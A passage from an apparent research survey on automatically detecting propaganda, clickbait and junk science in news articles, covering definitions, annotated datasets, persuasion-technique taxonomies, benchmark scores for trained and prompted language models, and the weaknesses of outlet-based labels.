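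The outlet labels are also less reliable than the scores suggest. Jose and colleagues had annotators reread 500 QProp articles, 250 from propaganda outlets and 250 from other outlets, and kept those on which at least two annotators agreed. This left 135 propaganda articles and 346 others. Since only 250 articles came from non-propaganda outlets, at least 96 of the 250 from propaganda outlets (38%) had the wrong label. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was moderate at first, at about 0.6, and rose to about 0.85 after they discussed their differences and labelled the articles again.

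### Marking techniques in passages

*Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which reports on an early competition, explains that intent is hard to prove, but anyone can look for particular techniques in a text. A program that marks techniques can also show readers why it flagged an article. The idea of identifying propaganda by its techniques goes back to 1937, when the Institute for Propaganda Analysis published a list of seven "devices", including name calling and "band wagon".

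*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) expanded the list to 18 techniques. Annotators marked these techniques in 451 articles, most from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considered propagandistic.

| Technique | What the writer does | Times marked |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | Gives the target a name that readers hate or admire | 1,294 |
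| Repetition | Repeats a message until readers accept it | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem bigger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Wins support by making the alternative frightening | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Blames one cause or group when there are several causes | 233 |
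| Slogans | Uses a short, striking phrase | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Treats a claim as true because an authority supports it | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones | 134 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Ends discussion with a phrase like "it is what it is" | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Answers criticism with a charge of hypocrisy | 76 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Discredits an idea by linking it to a hated group | 66 |
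| Red herring | Brings in something irrelevant | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Urges readers to do what everyone else is doing | 17 |
| Obfuscation | Is deliberately unclear | 17 |
| Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of an opponent's view | 15 |

The list leaves out card stacking, the selective use of facts, because an annotator would need other sources to notice it. The method therefore cannot detect articles that mislead by selecting true statements. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues cite an article that praised Senator Joe Manchin as one of the only Democrats to stand for President Trump at the State of the Union address. Pictures show that other Democrats stood too, but a reader could not tell this from the article alone.

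Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators because, in early trials, ordinary readers rarely recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs. A 2018 survey that Menzner and Leidner cite shows a similar effect. Among left-wing respondents, 41% thought the BBC leaned right and only 9% thought it leaned left, while right-wing respondents mostly thought the opposite.

Even professionals found the work difficult. Two annotators read each article separately, then settled their differences with a third person. On the first reading, agreement about which passages to mark was only 0.30 for one pair of annotators and 0.34 for the other, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed more often because one of them had missed a passage than because they had labelled it differently. The 7,485 marks the teams finally accepted included 5,921 that only one annotator had made on the first reading.

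This invented sentence illustrates the annotators' task: "Either we throw out the parasites at City Hall tonight, or our proud town will be rubble by Christmas."

| Passage | Technique |
|---|---|
| "parasites" | Name calling |
| "our proud town" | Flag-waving |
| "rubble by Christmas" | Exaggeration |
| "our proud town will be rubble by Christmas" | Appeal to fear |
| The whole sentence | Black-and-white fallacy |

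For each mark, the annotator records the technique and the positions of the first and last characters. Another annotator might reasonably also mark "parasites" as loaded language, or leave out the flag-waving mark. The marks don't depend on who wrote the sentence, which could come from a foreign influence campaign or an angry letter to the local paper. A calm article that reported every complaint against the council and none of its replies might be more effective propaganda, yet it could have no marks.

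SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made this into a standard test. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, reduced the 18 techniques to 14 by merging or dropping the rarest. The collection grew to 536 articles, and 44 teams submitted results. In one task, a program had to find the passages that contained any technique, with partial credit for overlap. If the annotators marked "stupid and petty" and the program marked "stupid and petty things", its F1 for that passage would be 0.82. In the other task, the program received the passage and had to name the technique, and the best system reached an F1 of only 0.62.

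SemEval-2023 Task 3 covered 23 techniques and included articles in nine languages, three of which were kept from the teams until the test. SemEval's invitation describes the techniques as "persuasion techniques" and gives the aim as understanding what makes a text persuasive, so marking a technique in an article no longer implies that the article is propaganda. Programs also had to classify each article as opinion, reporting or satire. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual News Genre Classifier*, which grew out of an entry to the competition, defines opinion partly as an attempt to persuade readers to adopt a position. Every opinion article would therefore be propaganda under the Institute's 1938 definition.

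### Techniques in ordinary journalism

Persuasion techniques also appear in news that isn't propaganda, so their presence doesn't prove that an article is propaganda. Da San Martino and colleagues' examples for the 2020 competition include a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus emergency "Public Enemy Number 1" (name calling) and a report of Trump saying that the risk to Americans "remains very low" (minimisation). In both cases the quoted source is using the technique, and reporting such remarks accurately is a normal part of journalism.

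Programs make this problem worse. Jose and colleagues trained detectors for six common techniques and examined their errors. The name-calling detector could flag a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". The loaded-language detector flagged a statement that sugar prices were "languishing", and the fear detector did not reliably distinguish alarmism from factual reports about earthquakes.

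Techniques are still useful evidence of propaganda. Jose and colleagues found that, in human-written articles, each of the six techniques appeared significantly more often in propaganda than in other news. An article's genre is weaker evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Faye and colleagues (2026) in which 78% of propagandist articles counted as opinion, but so did 55% of mainstream ones. In an equal mix of the two, an opinion article would have a 59% chance of being propaganda, compared with 50% for an article picked at random.

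A count of techniques therefore measures how strongly an article is written to persuade. To classify the article as propaganda, one also needs to know whose interests it serves and whether it is part of a wider effort. The outlet's history or ownership may provide this information, but that evidence comes from outside the article.

### Eleven labels for 95 French articles

Readers can nevertheless tell some kinds of propaganda from ordinary news without knowing the source. For *Exposing propaganda* (2024), Faye, Icard and colleagues collected articles from five websites that appeared after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. NewsGuard and Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, had identified all five as propaganda sources. Six annotators read 48 of these articles mixed with 47 from French newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*, with the web addresses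 removed.

The annotators marked each article yes or no on 11 labels: vague, subjective, exaggeration, pejorative, descriptive, propaganda, satirical, dishonest title, adequate sources, fake news and false information. The manual described propaganda as a biased presentation that seems to serve the interests of a state or organisation above all. This is narrower than Subbiah and colleagues' definition, because it excludes a columnist who argues for her own view.

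Every label separated the two groups except "satirical", which the annotators hardly used. Nobody applied "fake news" or "false information" to a newspaper article. According to Icard and colleagues' later summary, the annotators found adequate sources in 80% of the newspaper articles and 35% of the others. The propaganda label was most closely associated with "fake news", "pejorative" and "exaggeration", so readers seem to associate propaganda with hostility and overstatement. However, the annotators applied all the labels to an article in one sitting, so a bad first impression may have influenced the labels they chose afterwards.

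The study's designers were among the six annotators, which makes the result less surprising. Five articles named their source and a paywall had cut off eleven others, but the main differences remained after Faye and colleagues removed these 16. For every label, the annotators agreed less on the propaganda articles than on the newspaper articles.

Faye and colleagues also looked for textual features that could explain the annotators' choices. VAGO, a program that counts vague and subjective expressions, explained only a little. Its vagueness score had a correlation of 0.25 with the propaganda label, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Classifiers trained on these sites achieved near-perfect scores partly by using clues that have little to do with persuasion. The propaganda sites used the spelling "Kiev" more often, while the newspapers more often used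 "Kyiv", included more commas and named more days of the week. These differences may be reliable for identifying this campaign, but they would not help detect propaganda about a French election.

### Language models as propaganda detectors

Recent studies have tested how well language models find techniques, on tasks of very different difficulty.

| Task | Articles | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
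| List the techniques in an article | SemEval-2020 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.64 |
| Detect a technique in a sentence | 2019 corpus, six techniques | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.82 |
| Mark the exact passages | Indian news, 20 techniques | Mistral Small 3.2, fine-tuned | 0.41 |
| Mark the exact passages | SemEval-2020 | Mistral Small 3.2, fine-tuned | 0.24 |

*Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) compared 17 prompted models. A much smaller fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, was almost as good as Gemini at 0.63, while Llama 3 scored only 0.27. The paper presents its best scores as an improvement on the winner of the 2020 competition, but the tasks were different. The 2020 systems had to name the technique used in a particular passage. Here, a model got credit for reporting loaded language if it appeared anywhere in the article. Articles in the 2019 corpus contain it nearly seven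 times on average, so a program that reported it for every article would probably do well.

Gemini scored 0.94 on loaded language but only 0.18 on bandwagon, and its scores for the 14 techniques average 0.52. Its overall score is higher, apparently because that score pools all the answers, which gives common techniques more weight. Asking models to explain their answers did not reliably help. With this instruction, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the techniques the annotators had marked, but 63% of the techniques it reported were wrong.

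Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, gave models the harder task of marking exact passages. They used 1,266 articles about two political events in India, with 3,922 marked passages. They had a model write out its reasoning for each training article before marking the passages, and kept a new version of the reasoning only if it made the marking more accurate. They then used the best explanations as examples for new articles. Mistral's F1 was 0.26 with a plain instruction, 0.36 with these examples and 0.41 after fine-tuning. The human annotators scored 0.63 against one another on a similar measure, in a sample of 20 articles that deliberately included difficult cases.

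When Jose and colleagues switched from marking phrases to classifying sentences, F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 on the same collection. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding exactly where a technique begins and ends, which may not matter to someone who only wants a warning. The models in these studies are also older and weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

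Jose and colleagues' separate detector for whole articles reached an F1 of 0.98, but it could have done well just by learning to tell two collections of articles apart. In its training data, 350 of the 485 propaganda articles came from the 2019 corpus, and 346 of the 359 other articles came from QProp. The detector later agreed closely with human readers on 200 articles written by Llama 3.1, so it had learned something more general. But Llama had written those articles on request as either neutral news or propaganda with an "extreme and uncompromising viewpoint", and real propaganda is often less obvious.

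### A campaign that published its instructions

Researchers rarely get to see what a propagandist intended. Icard and colleagues' August 2026 study of Storm-1516 is an exception. This pro-Russian campaign used language models to rewrite news stories for websites posing as French media. The researchers collected 2,646 articles from 84 of these sites. One article went online with the model's checklist of its ten instructions still attached. The checklist marked each instruction as completed, including those to condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, write positively about Putin and remove all references to other media.

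Fifty of the sites had published at least one leak, such as a comment from the model about its instructions or a stray phrase in English. This count is approximate because a language model found the leaks and nobody measured its accuracy against human labels. Only one article contained the full checklist, although comments in others suggest that the operators gave similar instructions repeatedly.

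Icard and colleagues compared the campaign's articles with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from a French newspaper group. Quotations appeared in 11% of sentences in an average campaign article and 32% in an average newspaper article. The campaign's articles were also vaguer, more subjective and more negative. One accused Macron's government of worsening a bad economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

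Some of these differences match the instructions. An order to leave out other media would reduce quotations, and an order to condemn politicians would make the tone more negative. But the campaign's articles, unlike the newspaper's, were written by a language model, and a model rewriting stories for a legitimate publisher might also quote few people. The checklist is much better evidence of the campaign's purpose than any of the style measurements, but a more careful operator would have deleted it.

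## Clickbait: headlines that withhold or exaggerate

Clickbait is in one respect easier to study than propaganda, because researchers can usually look for it in a single line of text, either a headline or a teaser (a short message, such as a tweet, that links to the article). But every publisher wants people to click, so researchers have to decide what distinguishes clickbait from a good headline. Some look for missing information, some for exaggeration, and some for sensational or trivial stories.

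### Three definitions of clickbait

Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* ("Saved You a Click"), define clickbait as headlines and teasers that deliberately leave out information to make readers curious enough to click. The missing information creates a curiosity gap. In 1994 George Loewenstein described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and later research found that people feel it more strongly when they already know part of the answer. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) cites evidence that headlines can be too vague or too explicit to engage readers. But Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, pointed out that nobody had shown scientifically that Loewenstein's theory explains why clickbait works.

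Other definitions of clickbait focus on how the headline misrepresents the article. *8 Amazing Secrets for Getting More Clicks* (Biyani, Tsioutsiouliklis and Blackmer, 2016) defines clickbait as pages whose titles exaggerate their content, which is usually of low quality. OpenSources also includes exaggerated headlines in its definition, but describes the content under them as typically verifiable.

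In everyday use, "clickbait" often means sensational or trivial news. When Potthast and colleagues tested their instructions on paid online workers, the workers often labelled gossip as clickbait, so the researchers had to add a note telling them not to confuse clickbait with irrelevance.

The table applies the three definitions to four headlines. The ones about Morales and the crocodile are real examples from Mordecki and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

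| Headline | Withholds information | Misrepresents the article | Sensational or trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about what Bolivia's president Evo Morales wrote in his resignation letter | Yes | Not if the article quotes the letter | No |
| "Crocodile ate two sharks on an Australian beach" | No | No | Yes |
| "Council approves library budget", above an article about a postponed vote | No | Yes | No |
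| "You won't believe this star's shocking breakfast", above an article about porridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mordecki and colleagues label the Morales headline as clickbait even though it concerns serious politics. They don't count the crocodile headline, because it tells the whole story. The library headline is false, but few people would call it clickbait, so misrepresentation without some kind of lure is not enough. Clickbait also doesn't have to misrepresent anything. One Argentine headline invited readers to find out the day's unofficial price of the dollar, and the article gave the price as 145 pesos.

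Whether a headline withholds anything depends on what its readers already know. Mordecki and colleagues' annotators had to judge each headline as an average reader of that outlet would have on the day it appeared. A June 2020 headline about an unnamed golfer who tested positive for coronavirus at a PGA Tour tournament is not clickbait, because the news was that the tour had its first case. A November 2020 headline about an unnamed Real Madrid player who tested positive is clickbait, because by then matches went ahead despite positive tests and readers wanted to know who would miss the game. The two headlines are worded very similarly, so a program that receives only the text will have difficulty distinguishing them.

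Because intent is hard to prove, the annotators ignored the word "deliberately" in the definition. Potthast and colleagues defined clickbait by whether readers perceive a message as bait, rather than by the publisher's intention. This definition misses clickbait that works without readers noticing.

### Features of the headline and the article

Most detectors look for similar features. The table shows them in an invented headline, "You'll never guess which 3 foods this doctor refuses to eat!"

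| Feature | In the example | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reference | "this doctor" | Headline |
| Number | "3" | Headline |
| Question | "which 3 foods", though without a question mark | Headline |
| Punctuation | The exclamation mark | Headline |
| Informality | "You'll never guess" | Headline, or the whole page |
| Mismatch | The article names one food, and the doctor is allergic to it | Headline and article |

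A forward reference is a word or phrase that points to something only the article identifies. *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) compared the grammar of clickbait and non-clickbait headlines in Croatian. Determiners, the class of words that includes "this", were 2.3 times as frequent in clickbait, and pronouns were 1.9 times as frequent. Proper nouns were 1.5 times as frequent in non-clickbait headlines, which makes sense, because a name would reveal some of what clickbait withholds.

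Numbers are less helpful for identifying clickbait. They often introduce lists, as in "10 secrets", but they also give death tolls and election results. In the Croatian headlines, numbers were 1.3 times as frequent outside clickbait as in it.

Question marks are a reliable but rare sign of clickbait. Mordecki and colleagues tested a rule that flagged any text with a question mark. It was right 93% of the time but found only 26% of the clickbait. Some questions are harmless, such as those the teaser answers or those about the reader's own memories.

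In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) treat exclamation marks, question marks, quotation marks, opening brackets and hashtags as signs of clickbait, and commas, full stops, colons and percentage signs as signs of ordinary news.

Informality covers slang, addressing the reader as "you", and simple language. One common measure of simplicity is the Flesch reading-ease score:

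206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

The headline about the doctor has 11 words and 15 syllables, so it scores about 80, which is easy to read. Biyani and colleagues measured the informality of the whole web page and found it a strong indicator of clickbait.

These features describe how clickbait usually sounds and do not directly measure whether anything is missing. Michaluk and colleagues' "baitness" score, for example, has a component for curiosity:

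√((second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait words) / 4).

Speculative words include "might" and "possibly", and bait words include "hilarious". The score cannot exceed 1, and a headline with one "you" and none of the other words scores 0.5. The headline about Morales's letter appears to have none of these words, so it would score zero even though it relies entirely on curiosity to attract readers.

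Mismatch is the only feature in the table that can't be detected without the article. A program can turn the headline and the article into lists of numbers that reflect the meanings of their words, then measure how similar the lists are. This may catch a headline about a different subject from the article, but it is unlikely to catch the false headline about the library, because "approves" and "postpones" appear among much the same words.

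Detectors have relied mostly on the headline or teaser. *Machine Learning Based Detection of Clickbait Posts in Social Media* (2017) describes a system with 180 features, 175 from the post, two from the article and three from comparing them. Some posts that readers had labelled as clickbait matched their articles completely, so a better measure of mismatch would not have helped detect them. But a program cannot tell from a headline alone whether it exaggerates.

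### Datasets and competitions

For *Stop Clickbait* (2016), one of the first studies of automatic detection, Abhijnan Chakraborty and colleagues took clickbait headlines from sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy, and non-clickbait headlines only from Wikinews. Their detector was 93% accurate. Researchers still use an expanded set of 32,000 headlines, half of them clickbait. According to *Semi-Supervised Confidence Network aided Gated Attention based Recurrent Neural Network* (2018), the headlines in this set came from ten outlets, including The New York Times and The Guardian.

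To build a more representative collection, Potthast and colleagues took 38,517 tweets from 27 of the most retweeted English-language news publishers and had five paid workers rate each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. A graded scale suits clickbait because every message with a link encourages clicks to some extent. Agreement on the four grades was only 0.21 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. It rose to 0.36 when the researchers merged the grades into two classes.

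*The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes a competition based on this collection. Thirteen teams submitted programs that predicted each tweet's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The best program had a mean squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.074 for always predicting the overall average. Its typical error was about 0.18 (the square root of 0.033), roughly half the distance between neighbouring grades.

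When the organisers reduced the ratings to two classes, the same program had an F1 of 0.683 and an accuracy of 85.6%. Accuracy is a poor guide here too, since another entry found only 1.2% of the clickbait and still had an accuracy of 76.4%. Mordecki and colleagues give 0.74 as the best later F1 on this collection, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

The 2023 SemEval competition included a different task, clickbait spoiling, in which a program supplies the information that a teaser withholds. For the headline about the dollar, the spoiler would be "145 pesos". Michaluk and colleagues describe the data as about 4,000 posts from social media accounts that expose clickbait, with spoilers that are either extractive (copied from the article) or abstractive (newly written). Spoiling only works on clickbait that withholds something, so it doesn't apply to the crocodile headline.

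### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Anđelić and colleagues built a Croatian dataset by sampling headlines from 2000 to 2024 across mainstream and fringe outlets. Five volunteers judged each headline without seeing the article. They labelled 53% of the 2,907 usable headlines as clickbait, and the share stayed near half throughout the period. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.53).

The best detector was BERTić, a language model trained on South Slavic languages, which reached an F1 of 0.78 after fine-tuning. Logistic regression on word counts reached 0.67. More than half the headlines were clickbait, so flagging every headline would score about 0.7, and the word-count model's F1 is no evidence of skill. But its accuracy was 63%, compared with 55% for flagging every headline, which shows that it had learned something.

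The prompted language models often flagged factual headlines with dramatic wording as clickbait, such as one that called Niko Kovač's appointment as Bayern Munich's coach a "sensation". They missed neutrally worded headlines that withheld context, such as one about an unnamed man on a party's candidate list whose father sat on the election commission. The models seem to have responded to sensational language, while the volunteers paid more attention to missing information.

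*An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) lists ten clickbait tactics, with the aim of building a detector that can explain why a headline is clickbait. Four of the tactics withhold information: curiosity gaps, ambiguous references, unfinished narratives and provocative questions. The other six are exaggeration, sensationalism, emotional triggers, lists and superlatives, direct appeals to the reader, and unexpected associations.

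The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o rewrite real headlines using chosen tactics, so they knew which tactics each new headline was supposed to contain. A headline about Meta's shares slumping because of its spending plans became "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" One fine-tuned BERT model detected clickbait and another identified the tactics.

The detector's F1 was 0.91, but it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing rather than clickbait. In both examples that Nofar and colleagues print, the rewritten headline capitalises nearly every word and the original does not. A program could separate such pairs by capitalisation alone. The tactic labels record which tactics GPT-4o was told to use, and a reader might notice different ones.

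Michaluk and colleagues' hybrid detector uses OpenAI's embedding model to turn each headline into 1,000 numbers that represent its meaning, then adds 15 hand-made features, such as measures of punctuation, superlatives and reading ease. The program XGBoost then builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. The detector reached an F1 of 0.82 with the features alone, 0.86 with the embeddings alone and 0.909 with both.

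The same team built the detector into a browser extension, described in *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026). The extension puts coloured warnings next to links and, once the reader opens an article, shows a one- or two-sentence spoiler written by GPT-4o-mini. The team does not report how accurate the spoilers are.

The detector's test set contained 1,993 clickbait headlines and 2,007 others. The detector found 1,785 of the clickbait headlines and wrongly flagged 150 of the others, so 92% of its warnings were correct. Clickbait is less common in most news feeds. If it made up a quarter of headlines, as it did in the tweets Potthast and colleagues studied, 80% of the warnings would be correct at the same error rates. If it made up a tenth, 57% would be correct.

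### Trained models and prompted models

All four of these recent studies compared trained detectors with prompted language models. The table gives the best F1 for each approach.

| Study | Trained model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Mordecki and colleagues (Spanish) | BETO, 0.84 | GPT-4, 0.37 |
| Anđelić and colleagues (Croatian) | BERTić, 0.78 | Mistral 7B, 0.73 |
| Nofar and colleagues (English, partly generated) | BERT, 0.91 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.47 |
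| Michaluk and colleagues (English) | Hybrid, 0.91 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.84 |

The trained model did better in every comparison, but the two largest gaps are misleading. Mordecki and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each headline was clickbait without giving it their definition, while BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, could learn that definition from 2,100 training examples. GPT-4 found only 25% of the clickbait, but 71% of the headlines it flagged were clickbait, so it may have been using a narrower definition.

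Nofar and colleagues' study seems to have tested BERT and the prompted models on different mixes of headlines. The models' accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 49% of BERT's test headlines were clickbait, compared with only 11% to 16% of the prompted models'. F1 falls when the target class is rarer. On an even mix of clickbait and other headlines, the prompted models' error rates would give F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7. BERT would still score higher, but it had also been trained on headlines generated by GPT-4o, as the test headlines were.

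Better prompts can close part of the gap. In Michaluk and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.71 to 0.82 when the prompt included examples as well as a definition. But a definition can also lower the score. In Anđelić and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 with a bare instruction in English, 0.68 with examples and 0.43 with a definition. The volunteers may not have applied that definition strictly, so a model that followed it more closely would match their labels less often.

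Training therefore seems to help partly by teaching a model how a particular group of annotators uses the word "clickbait". This helps on a test labelled by the same people, but it might not help a reader with a different idea of clickbait. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at working out what a headline leaves out.

### Outlet labels and reader labels

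Clickbait detectors' scores depend heavily on where the labels came from. Potthast and Hagen noticed that early detectors had F1 scores of either about 0.75 or about 0.95. The three studies with the higher scores all used headlines labeled according to the outlet's reputation.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Human agreement (kappa) | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early English headlines | Outlet's reputation, then a check by readers | 0.79 | About 0.95 |
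| English tweets from 2017 | Readers, with short instructions | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Croatian headlines | Readers | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Spanish tweets | Readers, with detailed rules | 0.825 | 0.84 |

The outlet-based headlines are easier to classify partly because a detector can learn the outlets' styles and subjects instead of clickbait. Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) report 96.9% accuracy on the 32,000 headlines with *ClickGuard*, which is unrelated to the browser extension of the same name. A version that used only length, punctuation and counts of word types reached 88%.

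Chawla and colleagues also report 94.4% on the tweets from the 2017 competition, which would be far above earlier results. But they count 15,536 clickbait tweets and 6,497 others, while earlier users of the data found about one clickbait tweet for every three others. The classes may have been swapped, so this score is hard to compare with others.

The readers who checked the outlet-based labels mostly agreed with one another, but Potthast and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the readers may have been able to see where each headline came from. Amol Agrawal took news headlines from one Reddit forum and clickbait from another, and admitted that agreement among his assessors was high because the headlines were already in well-defined categories.

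Labeling headlines by outlet also misclassifies many of them. Potthast and colleagues found clickbait from nearly every major publisher, and BuzzFeed and Breitbart, which used it most, also posted ordinary headlines. *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo* (2023) reports that the share of clickbait in a Romanian collection ranged from 17% to 71% depending on the outlet. Subbiah and colleagues trained their clickbait detector on website labels, which have the same weakness.

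Some of the difference in scores may be legitimate, because headlines from Upworthy and Wikinews are mostly clear cases, which a good detector should get right. Annotators agreed closely on the Spanish tweets, which shows that reader labels need not be noisy, although two of the three annotators had written the rules themselves. Among the three reader-labelled datasets, detectors did better where people agreed more, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to prove that agreement was the reason.

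A fairer test would use headlines labelled by readers, from outlets that were not in the training data, as the Romanian study does. By contrast, McCutcheon, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Binary classification for perceived quality of headlines and links*, trained a program on 57.5 million headlines and links labelled by their website's quality rating. The program was 90.3% accurate, but its training and test data came from the same 614 websites.

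Michaluk and colleagues' F1 of 0.909 comes from data that combines outlet-based labels with reader ratings. Before they balanced the classes, the 32,000 headlines labelled by outlet made up about a third of the data, and the tweets rated by readers made up slightly more. They report only one combined score, so the score on the tweets alone could be much lower.

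## Junk science: unsupported claims presented as scientific fact

A reader can often recognise clickbait from the headline alone, but recognising junk science usually takes some knowledge of the science. Whether a claim is junk science depends on how good the evidence for it is, and most of that evidence is in research papers rather than in the article. A classifier given only the article must rely on other signs, such as the article's subject and tone.

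### What counts as junk science

OpenSources uses the tag for websites that promote pseudoscience, metaphysics, "naturalistic fallacies" or other scientifically dubious claims. Pseudoscience, such as astrology, imitates science without meeting its standards. Metaphysics is normally the branch of philosophy that deals with the basic nature of reality, but Zimdars probably meant talk of spirits and healing energies. She probably used "naturalistic fallacies" to mean appeals to nature, which treat a remedy as safe and effective because it is natural. Natural substances can be harmful, and *The Hallmarks of Pseudoscience* (2026), from the McGill Office for Science and Society, gives the example of asbestos.

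Subbiah and colleagues define junk science as "untested or unproven theories presented as scientific fact". This definition depends more on how confidently a claim is presented than on the article's subject, so a gushing article about a promising new drug might count, while a sceptical one about astrology would not. The students who applied the definition were not allowed to look anything up, so they had to guess whether anyone had tested a theory, based on the article's wording or what they already knew.

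Other writers use the term more narrowly. Gelman (2016), in *science journalist recommends going easy on bigfoot*, applies it to ideas such as power posing, the claim that standing in a confident posture makes people more powerful. Such ideas don't contradict any known science. EBSCO's *Pseudoscience and junk science* describes junk science as the misuse of scientific data to promote an agenda, as when the tobacco industry cast doubt on health risks. In that sense, an article could cite only real data and still be junk science.

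### Telling science from pseudoscience

Philosophers call the problem of telling science from pseudoscience the demarcation problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* quotes Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates concludes that only someone who knows medicine can tell a doctor from a quack. Modern philosophers have mostly looked for a criterion that doesn't require such expertise.

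Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. Einstein's general relativity predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a specific amount, and observations during the 1919 eclipse could have proved it wrong. Popper thought Freud's psychoanalysis was too vague for any observation to disprove. His critics answered that astrology makes testable predictions, which have failed, and that physicists treat string theory as science although nobody can currently test it.

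Popper accepted that some pseudosciences are testable, but said that a theory loses its scientific status if its supporters refuse to accept a failed test. Even this is too strict, because astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They looked for another planet instead and found Neptune. They also looked for a planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but found none because that time Newton's theory was wrong.

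In 1983 Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion that separates science from non-science, because the sciences are too varied for any set of conditions to cover all of them and nothing else. The philosopher Michael Ruse had told an Arkansas court in 1981 that creationism was not science, partly because nobody could falsify it. Laudan objected that most philosophers no longer trusted falsifiability as a criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that few complex concepts can be defined by such a set of conditions. Nobody can define "game" that way, for example, but the word is still useful because board games and ball games share enough features.

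Philosophers also agree far more on which cases are pseudoscience than on the criteria that define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025), they almost unanimously regard astrology, homeopathy and creationism as pseudosciences. This agreement makes it easier to collect clear training examples, but it helps less with borderline articles, where readers would most need a detector.

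The same entry gives Sven Ove Hansson's definition. In its broader version, a claim is pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable current knowledge and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. The doctrine requirement separates pseudoscience from ordinary error. Hansson imagines a biochemist who misreads one experiment on a muscle protein, and another who does sloppy work on many unrelated subjects. Both are doing bad science, but it would be pseudoscience if a biochemist kept running sloppy experiments in support of the same rejected idea about the protein.

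Hansson's definition fits common usage well but is hard to apply to a news article. Only specialists can say what the most reliable knowledge is, as Socrates argued, and a single article may not show whether its claim belongs to a doctrine.

### Four borderline articles

Four invented articles show how much the choice of definition matters.

- A newspaper announces that a pill prevents dementia. Its source is a preprint, a paper that other scientists have not yet reviewed, about 40 patients.
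- A magazine accurately reports a study that the journal later retracts because the data were faulty.
- A lifestyle site recommends ginger tea as a cure for migraine because it is natural and worked for the writer's aunt.
- A newspaper profiles a physicist who thinks flu viruses arrive from space, and explains why virologists disagree.

| Article | OpenSources | Subbiah and colleagues | Popper | Hansson |
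|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident preprint story | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Retracted study | Doubtful | Yes, after the retraction | No | If the study supports a rejected doctrine |
| Home remedy | Yes | Yes | No | If it belongs to a wider doctrine |
| Fringe hypothesis | No | No | No | No |

All four articles pass Popper's falsifiability criterion, because their claims are all testable. Popper meant the criterion for theories, and most bad health journalism makes testable claims that lack good evidence.

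The preprint story fits Subbiah and colleagues' definition better than the OpenSources one, because it clearly presents an unproven theory as fact but is not what OpenSources was set up to catch. A detector trained on OpenSources labels would learn from many examples of home remedies and few of overconfident newspaper reports.

The correct label for a news report can change when the study it covers is retracted. *The Lancet* published a paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and retracted it in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now uses the claim as an example of pseudoscience. A program that reads only the text would have to give a 1998 news report on the paper the same label before and after the retraction.

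### Three detection tasks

Researchers have approached the problem in three ways, each of which needs different input.

| Task | What the program needs | Which article it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the style and topics of junk science | The article | Home remedy |
| Check a claim against the literature | The article and a collection of research papers | Home remedy, retracted study |
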